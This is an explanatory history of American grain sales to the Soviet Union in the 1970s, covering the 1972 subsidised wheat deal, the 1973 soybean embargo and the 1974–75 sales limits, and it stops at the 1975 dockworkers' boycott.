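# Grain sales and the 1980 grain embargo as American leverage on the Soviet Union

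## Why did the Soviet Union start buying American grain?

The 1980 grain embargo was a partial suspension of American grain sales to the Soviet Union. President Jimmy Carter announced it on 4 January 1980, in response to the Soviet invasion of Afghanistan the month before, and President Ronald Reagan lifted it on 24 April 1981. While it lasted, the Soviet Union could still buy 8 million tons of American wheat and corn a year under a 1975 agreement between the two governments. Ten years before the embargo, there would have been almost no sales to suspend, because the Soviet Union bought very little grain from any country.

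Soviet grain imports rose quickly in the 1970s. According to *Lessons To Be Learned From Offsetting The Impact Of The Soviet Grain* (1981), a report by the General Accounting Office (GAO), the audit office of the US Congress, they averaged 1.6 million tons a year between 1956–57 and 1970–71, excluding 1963 and 1965, when the harvest was especially poor and the government bought heavily abroad. From 1971–72 to 1978–79 they averaged 14.5 million tons a year, and the United States supplied 62 percent of the grain. In the table below, the first two columns of figures are GAO's, and the last is one divided by the other.

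| Marketing year | American grain imported (million tons) | American share of Soviet grain imports | Soviet grain imports from all countries (million tons, approximate) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1971–72 | 2.9 | 37% | 8 |
| 1972–73 | 13.7 | 61% | 22 |
| 1973–74 | 7.9 | 72% | 11 |
| 1974–75 | 2.3 | 44% | 5 |
| 1975–76 | 13.9 | 54% | 26 |
| 1976–77 | 7.4 | 72% | 10 |
| 1977–78 | 12.5 | 68% | 18 |
| 1978–79 | 11.2 | 74% | 15 |

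A ton in these figures is a metric ton of 1,000 kg, equal to about 36.7 bushels of wheat or 39.4 bushels of corn. The marketing year runs from July to June, so it covers one harvest and the trade that follows. The 1975 agreement used a year running from October to September, and some official statistics use calendar years. *U.S. Embargoes on Agricultural Exports*, a study for the US International Trade Commission by Lipovsky, Grant and colleagues (1983), gives American grain shipments to the Soviet Union as 11.2 million tons in the 1978–79 marketing year, 15.5 million in the 1978–79 agreement year, and 18.4 million in calendar 1979.

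### A large harvest that nobody could count on

The Soviet Union was one of the largest grain producers in the world. In the CIA's *USSR* (1980), an assessment of the embargo from March of that year, analysts put the 1979 crop at 179 million tons, 58 million below the record crop of 1978. That makes the 1978 crop 237 million tons, at a time when American farmers were harvesting about 270 million tons of wheat and coarse grains. (Coarse grains are corn, barley, sorghum, oats and the like, which mostly go to animals.)

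The problem was how much the Soviet harvest varied from year to year. A fall of 58 million tons in one year is more than the whole American wheat crop of 1978–79. The official harvest figures for the 1960s, which the CIA's *The Soviet Grain Supply, 1971* (1971) lists beside the agency's own estimates, show similar swings: 121 million tons in 1965, 171 million in 1966, 148 million in 1967 and 170 million in 1968. The official figures also overstated the crop. Soviet statisticians weighed grain straight from the combine harvester, including excess moisture, weed seeds and broken kernels, and did not subtract losses on the way to storage. The CIA estimated that the usable harvest was about a fifth smaller.

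Weather was much of the reason the Soviet Union started buying American grain. Soviet farmers sowed almost three-quarters of the grain area in spring, and in the northern and eastern regions they had to finish harvesting by early October, before frost, rain or snow spoiled the remaining crop. In 1971 cool, wet weather delayed planting, and more than a fifth of all sowing took place after 25 May, well past the best time. By 1 September farms had cut only about 60 percent of the grain area, compared with the usual 70 percent. The CIA expected 140 to 145 million usable tons if the autumn was normal and no more than 135 million if it came early.

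Planning added to the problem. In 1975 the government set a harvest goal of 215 million tons, which Time (1975) called overly optimistic and blamed on pressure from Leonid Brezhnev, the Communist Party leader, for more livestock feed. Time expected the crop to fall 25 to 30 million tons short. By December, *Soviet harvest failure* (1975), in the New Zealand newspaper the Press, reported a shortfall of 80 million tons and the smallest harvest in ten years.

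### Why meat turned bad harvests into imports

Bad harvests alone do not explain the imports of the 1970s, though. After the harvest failures of 1963 and 1965, the Soviet Union imported more than 8 million tons of grain a year for three years. Imports then fell to about 2 million tons, and the country returned to its traditional position as a net exporter, selling to Eastern Europe and other client states. After 1971, it kept importing even in good years, including 15 million tons in the marketing year after the record 1978 crop.

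Soviet demand for livestock feed had grown. GAO's *Agricultural Trade* (1989) traces the shift to a government decision in 1970 to improve the Soviet diet by producing more beef and poultry. The CIA, writing at the time, dated the official meat campaign to 1969. The earlier date fits the feed statistics better, since the grain fed to livestock rose by roughly half between the 1968 and 1970 crop years.

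The government had reasons to raise meat output quickly. Meat consumption per person fell by 4 percent in 1969, according to the CIA's *Decreases in Soviet Meat Output Leads to Purchases from Free World Suppliers*. Incomes were rising while state shops sold meat at low fixed prices, and there was little else worth buying, so queues lengthened and some towns reported having no meat at all. Even in 1970, a year of record grain and meat output, supplies in the shops fell far short of demand, according to the CIA's *The Performance of Soviet Agriculture in 1970 and the Outlook for 1971*. Raising the price would have shortened the queues, but the government kept it low and tried to produce more meat instead.

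That choice required far more grain than it would have in the West, because Soviet farms turned grain into meat inefficiently. A Soviet pig or chicken needed about twice as much feed as an American one for each pound it gained. Pigs took about ten months to reach market weight, compared with six in the United States, and broiler chickens took 12 to 14 weeks, compared with eight. The CIA blamed feed with too little protein, poor breeding stock and bad management on state and collective farms.

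At first the extra grain came out of reserves. Farms fed about 15 million tons of wheat to animals in 1970, three times the normal amount and about a fifth of the crop. CIA analysts had believed that the country held 20 to 25 million tons of bread grain in reserve, but they cut that estimate sharply in 1971 after learning that farms used more grain as seed than the analysts had thought and that much of the stored wheat was probably unfit for people to eat. The estimate was uncertain because stocks were secret, but Soviet purchases also suggest that reserves were low. In June 1971, right after a record harvest and before anyone knew the size of the next one, the Canadian Wheat Board announced a sale of 3.27 million tons to the Soviet Union. The CIA estimated that wheat and meat imports for the year to June 1972 would cost at least $315 million in hard currency (money that Western sellers would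 accept), about 80 percent of what the Soviet Union had earned from oil sales to the developed West in 1970.

With the cushion gone, a poor harvest left two options. Farms could slaughter the animals they could not feed, which would increase the meat supply for a few months and then leave less than before, or the state could buy feed abroad. The Soviet leadership chose to import, and in 1980 the CIA attributed much of the decade's improvement in livestock to this policy. Meat output per person rose about 16 percent in the first half of the 1970s, but in 1978 the average Soviet citizen still ate only 70 percent as much meat as a Hungarian or a Pole and about 40 percent as much as an American. That July, after years of heavy spending on farms, Brezhnev (1978) conceded in *On the Further Development of Soviet Agriculture* that the return from agriculture was "still insufficient when compared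 with investment".

### Who sold, and to whom

Five exporters (counting the European Community, the forerunner of the European Union, as one) shipped about 90 percent of the wheat and coarse grain that crossed borders in 1978–79. Lipovsky and colleagues give these figures, with some looseness because crop years differ from country to country:

| Exporter | Grain exports, 1978–79 (million tons) | Share of world exports | Sold to the Soviet Union (million tons) |
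|---|---|---|---|
| United States | 89.2 | 55% | 11.2 |
| Canada | 17.4 | 11% | 2.1 |
| Argentina | 14.8 | 9% | 1.4 |
| European Community | 14.0 | 9% | 0.2 |
| Australia | 9.3 | 6% | 0.1 |

The American position was strongest in feed grain. The United States made 63 percent of the world's coarse grain exports in that year and 45 percent of its wheat exports. The Soviet Union imported 10 million tons of coarse grain, 8.3 million of them from the United States, and 5.1 million tons of wheat, 2.9 million of them from the United States. The Soviet leadership had therefore tied its promises to consumers to the programme that relied most on American grain.

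The Soviet state, through its own agencies, bought American grain from private trading companies, which bought it from farmers and country elevators (storage depots) and resold it at a profit. This gave the Soviets one advantage, because their negotiators knew the country's total needs and could deal with several companies at once, while each company knew only its own sales. The American government knew even less, since GAO found that in the early 1970s the government had no systematic way of tracking export sales and no rule requiring large importers to announce their plans. The huge Soviet purchases of 1972 caught it by surprise. The government also did not own most of the grain it might later want to withhold, so cutting off sales would mean ordering or asking private companies to stop selling.

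### What a seller needs to have leverage

Leverage is the ability to change another government's conduct by granting, withholding or threatening to withhold something it wants. The classic source for the idea in trade is *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade* (1945) by the economist Albert O. Hirschman, which Debaere (2025) still uses to introduce business students to the subject in *National Power and the Structure of Foreign Trade and the New Geoeconomics*. Hirschman started from the fact that a government can stop its country's trade with another. If the stoppage would hurt the other country, and that country could not easily find a new partner, its government has a reason to stay on good terms even without a threat. Both countries gain from trade and lose when it stops, so the power comes from the difference between their losses. Hirschman returned to the book's central theme,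 lopsided economic relations and their political uses, in his later essay *Beyond asymmetry*.

In a history of the 1972 sales, Evans writes that the Nixon administration expected them to encourage Soviet dependence on American agriculture, among other benefits, but that this dependence did not develop.

In 1978–79 the United States supplied 74 percent of Soviet grain imports, but those 11.2 million tons equaled about 5 percent of the Soviet harvest of 237 million tons. American grain grew relative to the harvest in bad years, when imports rose and the crop fell. After the poor harvest of 1979, the CIA expected the Soviet Union to take 25 million tons from the United States in 1980, equal to about 14 percent of the crop (somewhat more if the crop is discounted for water and waste). Since livestock ate about half of all grain, a loss on that scale would mean less meat for Soviet households,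 not a bread shortage.

A buyer's dependence on a good gives a seller little leverage if the buyer can get the same good elsewhere. The seller needs to be one of few, or to have the other sellers on its side. With 55 percent of world exports, the United States seemed to be in that position, and for corn it was. But the other four exporters sold some 55 million tons abroad in 1978–79, of which the Soviet Union bought less than 4 million. To replace every American ton, it would have had to outbid other customers for about a fifth of those exports. That is a lot of grain to buy in one season, but within reach of a buyer willing to pay. Grain is also fungible, since one country's corn feeds pigs as well as another's.

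The seller must also be able to bear its own loss. By the late 1970s, about a third of America's harvested acreage grew crops for export, and exports brought in about a fifth of net farm income, GAO reports. The Soviet Union bought about an eighth of American grain exports in 1978–79. A country can survive a loss of that size, and other buyers would take some of the grain. But the loss would fall first on farmers and grain companies, who had no part in the dispute and had political influence through their votes and representatives in Congress.

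Even a buyer with no other supplier may refuse a demand that is too great. In the 1983 talks on a second grain agreement, according to GAO, American officials apparently used their country's dominance in corn to get the Soviet Union to commit to buying more American wheat. That demand was small and, like the pressure, concerned the grain trade. In January 1980 the dispute was over the invasion of Afghanistan, which Soviet leaders had ordered only days before.

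## How did Soviet buyers get subsidised American wheat in 1972, and what followed?

In July and August 1972 Exportkhleb, the Soviet state grain-trading agency, bought more than 400 million bushels of American wheat (about 12 million tons) for some $700 million. This was 30 percent of an average American wheat crop of the time, according to *The Russian Wheat Deal* (Luttrell, 1973), an article for the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis. The US government lent the Soviet Union more than half of the money and paid a subsidy to the companies that sold the wheat. The American price of wheat nearly tripled over the next year, peaking in 1973, and Congress, the press and government auditors investigated what had gone wrong.

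### The credit agreement of 8 July

Early in 1972 American officials believed that they wanted to sell grain more than the Soviet Union wanted to buy it. That February a National Security Council committee listed what each side hoped to gain from trade. According to Evans, who worked from the Nixon administration's files, the committee put more trade, including in farm goods, at the top of the American list, above settlement of the Soviet debt for American supplies in the Second World War. It put Export-Import Bank loans and most-favoured-nation status at the top of the Soviet list, above grain on credit. The bank was a government lender that financed purchases of American goods, and the status would have given Soviet goods the same low import duties as other countries' goods. The officials also had some idea of how much American grain the Soviet Union wanted, because in January Alexei Manzhulo,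 a Soviet deputy minister of foreign trade, had indicated 2 to 3 million tons a year for five years.

By summer the Soviet Union needed several times as much grain. Thin snow had left the winter wheat in Ukraine exposed, and a cold snap in January may have killed 30 percent of the crop, according to a series on the deal by Washington Star reporter Fialka. Bad weather then delayed spring planting in western Siberia, and a hot, dry summer followed. The Soviet government also still needed feed for its meat programme.

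The Secretary of Agriculture, Earl Butz, went to Moscow in April to discuss grain sales and credit. He said the two sides agreed only when the Soviets accepted the regular terms of the Commodity Credit Corporation (CCC), the US Department of Agriculture (USDA) body that lends to farmers and finances exports. He said the United States could have got a signature sooner only by offering better terms than its established customers received.

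GAO's *Exporters' Profits On Sales Of U.S. Wheat To Russia* describes the agreement the two governments signed on 8 July. The Soviet Union promised to buy at least $200 million of American grain in the first year. The United States offered $750 million in credit over three years, of which the Soviets could owe no more than $500 million at any one time. The interest rate was 6⅛ percent on grain delivered by the end of March 1973, and after that it moved with the rates on the CCC's other loans. By October 1973 the Soviets had borrowed about $395 million to buy wheat and repaid about $13 million.

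The low price came from an export subsidy that USDA had offered on wheat for any foreign buyer since 1949, not from the credit, which let the Soviet Union pay later at roughly commercial interest rates.

### One buyer and six sellers

The Soviet delegation that reached Washington at the end of June had two teams. Nikolai Patolichev, the minister of foreign trade, led the team that negotiated the credit with American officials. Nicolai Belousov, the president of Exportkhleb, led the other, which, according to Fialka, began telephoning executives of the big grain companies on 29 June from a suite in the Madison Hotel.

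The Soviet team met each company separately. The companies competed hard and were mostly privately owned, and they did not tell each other what they had discussed. W. B. Saunders, Cargill's chief trader, brought his negotiators to Washington on Saturday 1 July. The Soviets talked about corn and barley, and changed the subject when he mentioned wheat. He took them to lunch, offered to negotiate, and went home to Minneapolis to wait for a call. By then the team had also met officers of two rivals, Bunge and Cook Industries.

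A company sold the first wheat on 5 July, three days before the governments signed the credit agreement. Late in the month a Soviet mission came back to New York and said that it wanted wheat only. By the end of August six companies had sold the following quantities, according to GAO:

| Seller | Wheat sold to Exportkhleb (million bushels) | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Continental Grain | 196.6 | 46% |
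| Louis Dreyfus | 82.7 | 19% |
| Cargill | 73.5 | 17% |
| Cook Industries | 33.1 | 8% |
| Bunge | 22.0 | 5% |
| Garnac | 20.2 | 5% |
| Total | 428.1 | 100% |

That is four to six times the yearly quantity that Manzhulo had mentioned in January. (Luttrell gives the total as about 440 million bushels.)

Secrecy kept the price down. In a country with a large surplus, one company could expect to buy 20 million bushels at about the current price, but six companies together needed 428 million, too much to buy at that price. The contracts fixed the price, which averaged $1.61 a bushel for hard winter wheat, the main type.

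The companies had mostly sold wheat that they did not yet own. On 4 July, the five companies that let GAO see their records had together sold 6.5 million bushels more hard winter wheat than they had bought. They had to buy the wheat for the Soviet Union afterwards, while their own purchases were pushing up the price.

Senior officials at the agriculture and commerce departments later insisted they had not known the size of the purchases until the Soviets had finished buying. The news came out in August, after a trade publication received several calls from a man who called himself John Smith and claimed to belong to a British intelligence unit. Fialka could not identify him.

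### How the subsidy worked

For years, federal farm programmes had kept the American price of wheat above the world price. Exporters would have lost money selling abroad, so USDA paid them the difference. By Luttrell's count, it had spent about $4.3 billion subsidising the export of about 10.5 billion bushels before it suspended the subsidy in 1972.

Each day USDA estimated what wheat cost at American ports and set a subsidy rate that would bring the exporter's net cost down to a target price. In July 1972 the target was about $1.63 a bushel. To get the subsidy, an exporter telephoned USDA and offered to export a given quantity from a given port. USDA's acceptance registered the wheat and fixed the subsidy at that day's rate. The exporter collected the money after proving that the wheat had been shipped, and paid a penalty if the wheat was not shipped.

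On 3 July hard winter wheat cost $1.68¼ at the port, and a 5-cent subsidy brought the net price to $1.63¼. As the companies bought wheat for the Soviet contracts, the port price rose and USDA raised the subsidy with it. USDA had assured the exporters that it would hold the net price to a target of about $1.63, and it did so until the second week of August. On 25 August it told them to stop relying on the target for new sales. For contracts from before 24 August, it restored the old target for one more week, with a subsidy of 47 cents. It then reduced the subsidy in steps and suspended the programme on 22 September.

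Wheat that cost $2.12 at the port on 31 August therefore went to Exportkhleb for $1.61, with 47 cents from the Treasury, and the exporter lost 4 cents. An American miller had to pay the full market price. (Export subsidies generally had this effect, as GAO noted: foreign buyers paid less than American ones.)

Exporters did not have to register wheat on the day they bought it, and their choice of registration date could matter more than the contract price. The table applies GAO's daily prices and subsidy rates to a bushel sold to the Soviets at $1.61, excluding storage and interest.

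| Exporter buys wheat | Port price | Exporter registers | Subsidy | Result per bushel |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 July | $1.79 | 25 July | $0.15 | 3-cent loss |
| 25 July | $1.79 | 31 August | $0.47 | 29-cent profit |
| 23 August | $2.14 | 23 August | $0.38 | 15-cent loss |
| 31 August | $2.12 | 31 August | $0.47 | 4-cent loss |

Exporters waited for a higher subsidy before registering their sales. One bought 18 million bushels between July and early September but held back most of its registrations until September. It collected $6.9 million in subsidy, compared with the $3.7 million it would have received by registering as it bought. Another, which had sold the Soviets about 83 million bushels, registered almost all of its hard winter wheat on two days: about 20 million bushels on 14 July, at 13 cents a bushel, and 65 million on 1 September, at 47 cents. In the one week of the special rate,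 20 companies registered 280 million bushels, which at 47 cents a bushel cost the Treasury about $132 million.

Even so, the companies made little on the Soviet contracts. The five that let GAO see their records reported results ranging from a profit of 2 cents a bushel to a loss of 1.9 cents. They had sold below the target price, and after 7 August the subsidy no longer covered the whole gap. GAO thought the figures reasonably accurate, though it had to use average costs because exporters mix the wheat they buy for different customers. Louis Dreyfus refused to show GAO its records.

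The exporters had better opportunities to profit from sales to other countries than from sales to the Soviet Union. Between July and September they sold hard winter wheat to other countries at $1.70 to $2.00 a bushel and still collected a subsidy meant to bring the price down to $1.63. They could also register wheat for the subsidy before they had sold it. In January 1973, four months after the programme ended, one exporter sold about 100,000 bushels at 6 cents a bushel below the domestic price and claimed a subsidy of 23 cents a bushel. The auditors estimated possible profits of 2 to 53 cents a bushel on a sample of 50 such sales to other countries. The sample covered only 5.7 million bushels, too few to show what the exporters earned overall.

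### Did the government pay too much?

USDA had budgeted $67 million for wheat export subsidies in the fiscal year that began in July 1972, but it paid $316 million. About $156 million of that went to sales to other countries, which leaves about $160 million for the Soviet wheat, or about 37 cents a bushel.

GAO published its main criticism on 9 July 1973 in *Russian wheat sales and weaknesses in Agriculture's management of wheat export subsidy* (1973). Luttrell summarises its findings. USDA kept the target price low for several weeks after the sales began, which committed the government to excessive subsidies, and exporters could have made many of the sales with less help. USDA's trading rules were inadequate against the bargaining power of a state buyer. The department had also failed to give farmers timely information and had never properly evaluated the subsidy programme. Oregon Daily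 Emerald's *Blame food prices on the Russian wheat deal* (1973), a wire report from the next day, gave the conclusion that much of the more than $300 million in subsidies was probably unnecessary.

Luttrell replied that the auditors were judging with hindsight. His evidence was the futures market, where traders agree today on a price for grain to be delivered later. On 15 August 1972, well after the sales began, wheat for delivery the following May cost $1.85 a bushel in Chicago, a few cents more than wheat for immediate delivery. The actual price that May was $2.71. Traders underestimated soybeans by even more, pricing May delivery at $3.53 in mid-September when the eventual price was $8.27. Wheat stocks also looked ample. Including what was left from earlier crops, the United States had about 2.4 billion bushels for the year and had lately been using or exporting about 1.5 billion. That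 would have left some 900 million bushels, enough to fill the Soviet orders twice.

Events a year later also support Luttrell. At the end of May 1973 USDA used futures prices to estimate that farmers would get $2.40 a bushel for the new crop. On that basis it sent wheat farmers about $375 million in advance support payments, most of it by 6 July. The actual price averaged $3.99, at which the law would have given farmers nothing, and GAO found that the government had no way to get the money back. Officials and traders had not foreseen the price rise, and this mistake could not be explained as a favour to Soviet buyers.

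But futures prices can only reflect what traders know, and in the summer of 1972 they did not know how much wheat Exportkhleb was buying. Fialka reported that USDA had suppressed two reports, prepared in July and August, on the damage to Soviet wheat. If so, the government was partly responsible for the low futures prices. Luttrell's argument also works better for July than for late August, when wheat at the port cost more than $2. By then the exporters' sales to other countries were evidence that foreign buyers would pay more than the target, and USDA could have noticed this at the time.

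USDA defended the Soviet sales by claiming that they had saved the Treasury a net $457 million. Butz told Congress that savings on storage and farm support were about four times the subsidies on the Soviet wheat. Part of the saving was real. The government paid wheat farmers the difference between the market price and parity, a price meant to give them the purchasing power of 1910–14, so it paid less when the market price rose. According to GAO, these payments fell from $878 million for the 1971 crop to $723 million for the 1972 crop.

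The Treasury saved this money because consumers paid more for food. Luttrell thought USDA's position was consistent, since Congress had spent decades trying to raise farm prices, and he blamed the support programmes. Since 1961 they had kept about 50 million acres a year out of production, equal to roughly a sixth of the area planted, while the government paid to store the surplus and then to export it. He complained that critics of the wheat sale had attacked only the way USDA ran this system.

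### Why food prices rose

Luttrell lists prices for 15 August 1972 and 15 August 1973:

| Product | August 1972 | August 1973 | Rise |
|---|---|---|---|
| Wheat (bushel) | $1.51 | $4.45 | 195% |
| Corn (bushel) | $1.15 | $2.68 | 133% |
| Soybeans (bushel) | $3.36 | $8.99 | 168% |
| Steers (100 pounds) | $35.60 | $55.20 | 55% |
| Broiler chickens (pound) | $0.15 | $0.38 | 153% |

Wholesale food prices rose 29 percent. August 1973 was close to the peak. Most farm prices had fallen somewhat by October, though shop prices kept rising.

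The government had expected to export 650 million bushels of wheat in the year, but exporters shipped about 1.2 billion. If the forecast included no big Soviet order, Soviet purchases of 428 million bushels account for more than three-quarters of the difference. They also increased demand indirectly, because other foreign buyers saw stocks shrinking and bought early to cover their future needs.

Higher soybean and chicken prices are harder to blame on Exportkhleb. Peru's catch of the small fish it ground into animal feed fell sharply, and farmers who had used fishmeal for protein turned to soybeans. The American government briefly embargoed soybean exports in the summer of 1973. Bad weather cut wheat, rice, corn and peanut crops in other countries. The United States had what Luttrell calls an unfavourable autumn, possibly meaning a wet harvest season. Many American farmers had given up raising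 hogs after heavy losses in 1971, and others were keeping young cows for breeding, which temporarily reduced the supply of beef. The dollar had lost value against other currencies, so foreign buyers could afford more American grain, and the US money supply was growing fast. Luttrell did not estimate how much each of these factors raised prices.

In September 1972, before most of the rise in the price of wheat, Butz told Congress that the sale would add about half a cent to the cost of the wheat in a loaf of bread.

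### Hearings, charges and a reporting law

The sale became an election issue within weeks. On 14 September 1972, two months before the presidential election, Butz told a House subcommittee that the criticism was "patently political" and that the sale had added nearly $1 billion to the value of farmers' crops. He also warned that the attacks might drive Soviet buyers away (House Committee on Agriculture, *Sale of Wheat to Russia*, 1972).

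The subcommittee's chairman, Graham Purcell of Texas, thought the sale would do good in the end, but he complained on behalf of wheat farmers in the Southwest, who harvest early and had sold some of their crop before the price rose. The later rise also reduced support payments to farmers who had sold at the low price, because USDA calculated the payments from the national average price between July and November. Butz answered that farmers still owned 83 percent of the available wheat on 15 July. That figure included wheat left over from earlier crops, and at that date hardly anyone outside the companies knew about the Soviet purchases.

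The charge that drew the most attention concerned Clarence Palmby, who as an assistant secretary of agriculture had led the American credit negotiators to Moscow in April. On 8 June he resigned to become a vice president of Continental Grain, which then sold the Soviets almost half of the wheat they bought. Fialka found that on 5 April, shortly before the Moscow trip, Palmby had bought an apartment in New York and given Continental's president as a reference. On 2 July he helped a colleague show two members of the Soviet buying team around Washington. Palmby said they had not discussed business. Purcell told the hearing that the other big traders had also hired senior USDA officials or placed their own executives in government posts.

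GAO checked whether the companies had profited from inside information. A company that knew the Soviets were coming to buy wheat would have bought it beforehand, while it was cheap. None of the five had bought much, so the auditors concluded that the companies either had no inside information or had not used it. This finding is evidence against the most serious accusation, though Dreyfus's purchases remained unknown and the auditors could not check every foreign affiliate. It has no bearing on whether an official who negotiates with a company's future customer should then join the company.

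By 1973 newspapers were calling the deal the "great grain robbery". The columnist Jack Anderson cast the Soviets as the robbers, while other critics meant the grain companies. Senator Henry Jackson's investigators took up the case that summer, and the Senate Permanent Subcommittee on Investigations held four days of hearings in July and October (*Russian grain transactions*, 1973). The subcommittee's July 1974 report, *Russian grain transactions* (1974), recommended that the government thoroughly review the subsidy before using it again, so that companies could not use it "for profit or speculative purposes". *Grain Deal Report*, a column hostile to the sale, quotes a Senate committee as finding that the purchases caused grain shortages, which then spread to other foods.

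Few penalties followed. In 1974 USDA auditors reported that some exporters had misused the rules of the special August week, and the department claimed $6 million from nine companies. It never carried out the full review that GAO, the congressional audit agency, had asked for. USDA officials thought a review was unnecessary because they expected foreign demand to stay high. According to GAO, the department could still have restarted the subsidy in 1976 without asking Congress.

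In 1972 large traders reported their grain holdings and commitments every week to the Commodity Exchange Authority, the USDA agency that policed the futures markets, but the officials who ran the subsidy did not receive those reports. GAO thought the officials might have caught the Soviet purchases sooner if they had seen the reports. The Agriculture and Consumer Protection Act of August 1973 required USDA to monitor export commitments, and from that autumn exporters had to report their sales weekly.

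Companies file reports of this kind after they have signed contracts, so the reports leave out purchases a buyer is still planning. The Federation of American Scientists (1973) pointed to another gap that November. American companies could sell to their own subsidiaries abroad, which might resell the grain to anyone, and they could fill an order with another country's grain. A later GAO review, *Agricultural Export Reporting Issues*, found that the system had not worked as an early warning. Its data were often late or incomplete and did not cover prospective sales.

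### What the sale gained diplomatically

President Nixon and his national security adviser, Henry Kissinger, tied progress on one issue with the Soviet Union to progress on others, a practice they called linkage. According to Evans, they saw the wheat sale as part of this. They expected it to win farmers' support for détente, the policy of reducing tension with Moscow. They also expected the Soviet Union to become dependent on American grain, and hoped to use that dependence to gain its cooperation in foreign policy.

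There is little evidence that the United States used the credit agreement to obtain political concessions. The agreement's obligations were commercial, setting a minimum purchase, a limit on the debt and a rate of interest. Defense Secretary Melvin Laird had wanted to ease trade only slightly, and only as the Soviets cooperated in other areas, while the secretaries of state, commerce, labor and agriculture had favoured quicker and larger changes. The Soviets were thought to want most-favoured-nation status more than grain, but granting it required a vote in Congress, and Kissinger regarded it as a bargaining tool for later.

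American officials also did not know how much wheat the Soviets needed. In early July the Soviet negotiators, who knew their harvest was failing, accepted the American credit terms without mentioning the amount. If American officials had known, they might have asked for a higher price or a political concession. By the time they learned the size of the purchases, the companies had signed fixed-price contracts, and stopping the wheat would have forced the companies to break them.

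The order of events is also evidence against the idea that the wheat sales made the Soviets more restrained. The most important Soviet-American agreements of 1972, which limited nuclear weapons, were signed during Nixon's visit to Moscow in May, before the credit agreement and the wheat sales. The prospect of trade may have helped the mood there. In October 1973, when the Soviets had repaid very little of their grain debt, they flew weapons to Egypt and Syria during those countries' war with Israel. Fialka suggested that the purchases might explain reports of Soviet ships unloading flour in Chinese ports for North Vietnam, which was then at war with the United States, but did not confirm it. Even if the American wheat went to Soviet bakeries, it could have freed other grain for an ally.

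Evans concludes that the deal brought no meaningful cooperation and began a trade that survived the tensions between the two countries without easing them. He draws on the historian Raymond Garthoff, who argues that the two governments never meant the same thing by détente. The Americans saw it as a more cooperative way of containing Soviet power, while the Soviets saw it as American acceptance that they had become a military equal. On that reading, Soviet leaders had no reason to think that cheap wheat obliged them to show restraint abroad.

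The sale had a clearer effect on American politics. Until 1972 the government had struggled to find buyers for its surplus wheat. After a year of rising food prices, consumers had reason to want fewer sales to the Soviet Union, while farmers, who had just seen how much a large foreign buyer could raise the price of their crop, had reason to want more.

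## How did the United States limit grain sales between 1973 and 1979?

In 1973, 1974 and 1975 the US government limited farm exports to protect consumers from higher food prices, not to punish anyone. It stopped soybean exports to every country in 1973, and in the next two years it asked grain companies to stop selling to the Soviet Union. Officials feared that foreign orders, especially Soviet ones, would deplete American stocks after a bad harvest and raise prices as the 1972 wheat purchases had. The 1975 halt led to a five-year agreement on how much grain the Soviet Union could count on buying. While negotiating it, the Ford administration also tried to get cheap Soviet oil.

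### The soybean embargo

The Export Administration Act of 1969 let the president restrict exports to protect national security, to further foreign policy, or to conserve scarce goods and limit inflation from foreign demand. On 27 June 1973 the Secretary of Commerce used the last of these powers to stop all exports of soybeans, cottonseed, and their oil and meal.

Soybean meal is a protein feed, so a shortage makes meat more expensive. Lipovsky and colleagues recount that the government opened idle cropland to planting in January to increase the supply, but rain and floods delayed planting in spring. In February the dollar lost about 10 percent of its value, which made American soybeans cheaper abroad. On 13 June President Nixon put ceilings on all retail and wholesale prices, which gave exporters more reason to sell abroad. He also ordered them to report each week what they expected to ship.

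The embargo lasted five days. From 2 July the government licensed exports contract by contract, letting companies ship half of the soybeans and 40 percent of the meal they still owed customers. It lifted all controls on 1 October, when it could count on an adequate harvest.

Japan, an American ally with no part in the grain dispute, was the largest foreign buyer of American soybeans. It got 88 percent of its imported soybeans from the United States in 1973. It paid 78 percent more per ton than the year before, and Japanese feed and beef prices rose. Japan looked for other suppliers and helped to finance soybean processing in Brazil, but it kept buying American soybeans. Its imports of Brazilian beans reached 185,000 tons in 1973 and had almost disappeared by 1979. In 1982 the United States supplied 97 percent of the soybeans Japan imported. Brazil supplied 44 percent of Japan's soybean meal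 imports that year, but Japan bought only about 109,000 tons of meal.

The United States lost more market share in the rest of the world. Its share of soybean and soybean product exports fell from 80 percent in 1973–74 to 61 percent in 1982–83, though its exports grew from 24.7 million tons to more than 38 million. Lipovsky and colleagues conclude that the embargo gave the country a reputation as an unreliable supplier. The embargo probably does not explain the whole decline, since the high prices of 1973 also gave South American farmers a reason to plant soybeans.

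### The request of October 1974

Bad weather cut the American corn crop in 1974. In August, USDA lowered its estimate from 6.7 billion bushels to 4.9 billion. In October it lowered the estimate again to 4.7 billion, 17.5 percent less than the 1973 crop. Stocks were too low to cover the gap. In mid-1974 the country's stored wheat equalled 14 percent of the previous crop, compared with about half in 1972.

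On 4 October 1974 President Gerald Ford, without using any legal power, asked two grain companies to cancel contracts to sell the Soviet Union 2.3 million tons of corn and 0.9 million tons of wheat. The corn was only about 2 percent of the expected crop, but two years earlier nobody in the government had known how much more Soviet buyers intended to order. Three days after Ford's request, USDA set up a voluntary system in which exporters sought its approval before selling grain or soybeans abroad. The system lasted until March 1975.

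The dispute with the Soviet Union ended sooner. On 19 October the Soviet government agreed to limit its purchases to 2.2 million tons, about two-thirds of what it had ordered. GAO describes this as all corn, but Ford told a crowd in Sioux City, Iowa, on 31 October that he had released 40 million bushels each of corn and wheat, or about 2.1 million tons in total.

Ford was in Iowa to campaign for Wiley Mayne, a Republican congressman who had gone to the White House to protest against the suspension. His speech is in the Ford Library's *Grain Sales to the Soviet Union* (1975), a file from his press secretary's papers. Ford promised that the limit was temporary and said he had acted so that "no single nation cornered either the corn or wheat market". The only Soviet action he mentioned was buying grain.

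### The moratorium and the dockworkers

The Soviet crop failed in the summer of 1975, and USDA lowered its forecast from 210 million tons in June to 185 million in July. Ford at first welcomed the prospect of a sale, telling reporters on 12 July that he hoped for one because American farmers expected record crops, but that he would watch for the danger of selling too much. Soviet buyers had contracted for 4.2 million tons by 24 July and 10.3 million by 9 August, roughly the quantity the two governments had discussed. The Ford Library's *Memorandum of Conversation* (1975) records that in Helsinki on 2 August, Brezhnev reminded Ford of his assurance that 10 million tons would be no problem, provided that nobody made it public.

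On 11 August Butz, still Secretary of Agriculture, asked the companies to make no further sales to the Soviet Union until officials knew the size of the American crop, which might take until mid-October. The same day members of the International Longshoremen's Association, the dockworkers' union, refused to load grain onto ships bound for the Soviet Union because they thought the sales would raise food prices. The boycott had the more immediate effect because Butz's moratorium covered only new sales, while the dockworkers were refusing to load grain already under contract. That grain would take four to six months to ship at full speed.

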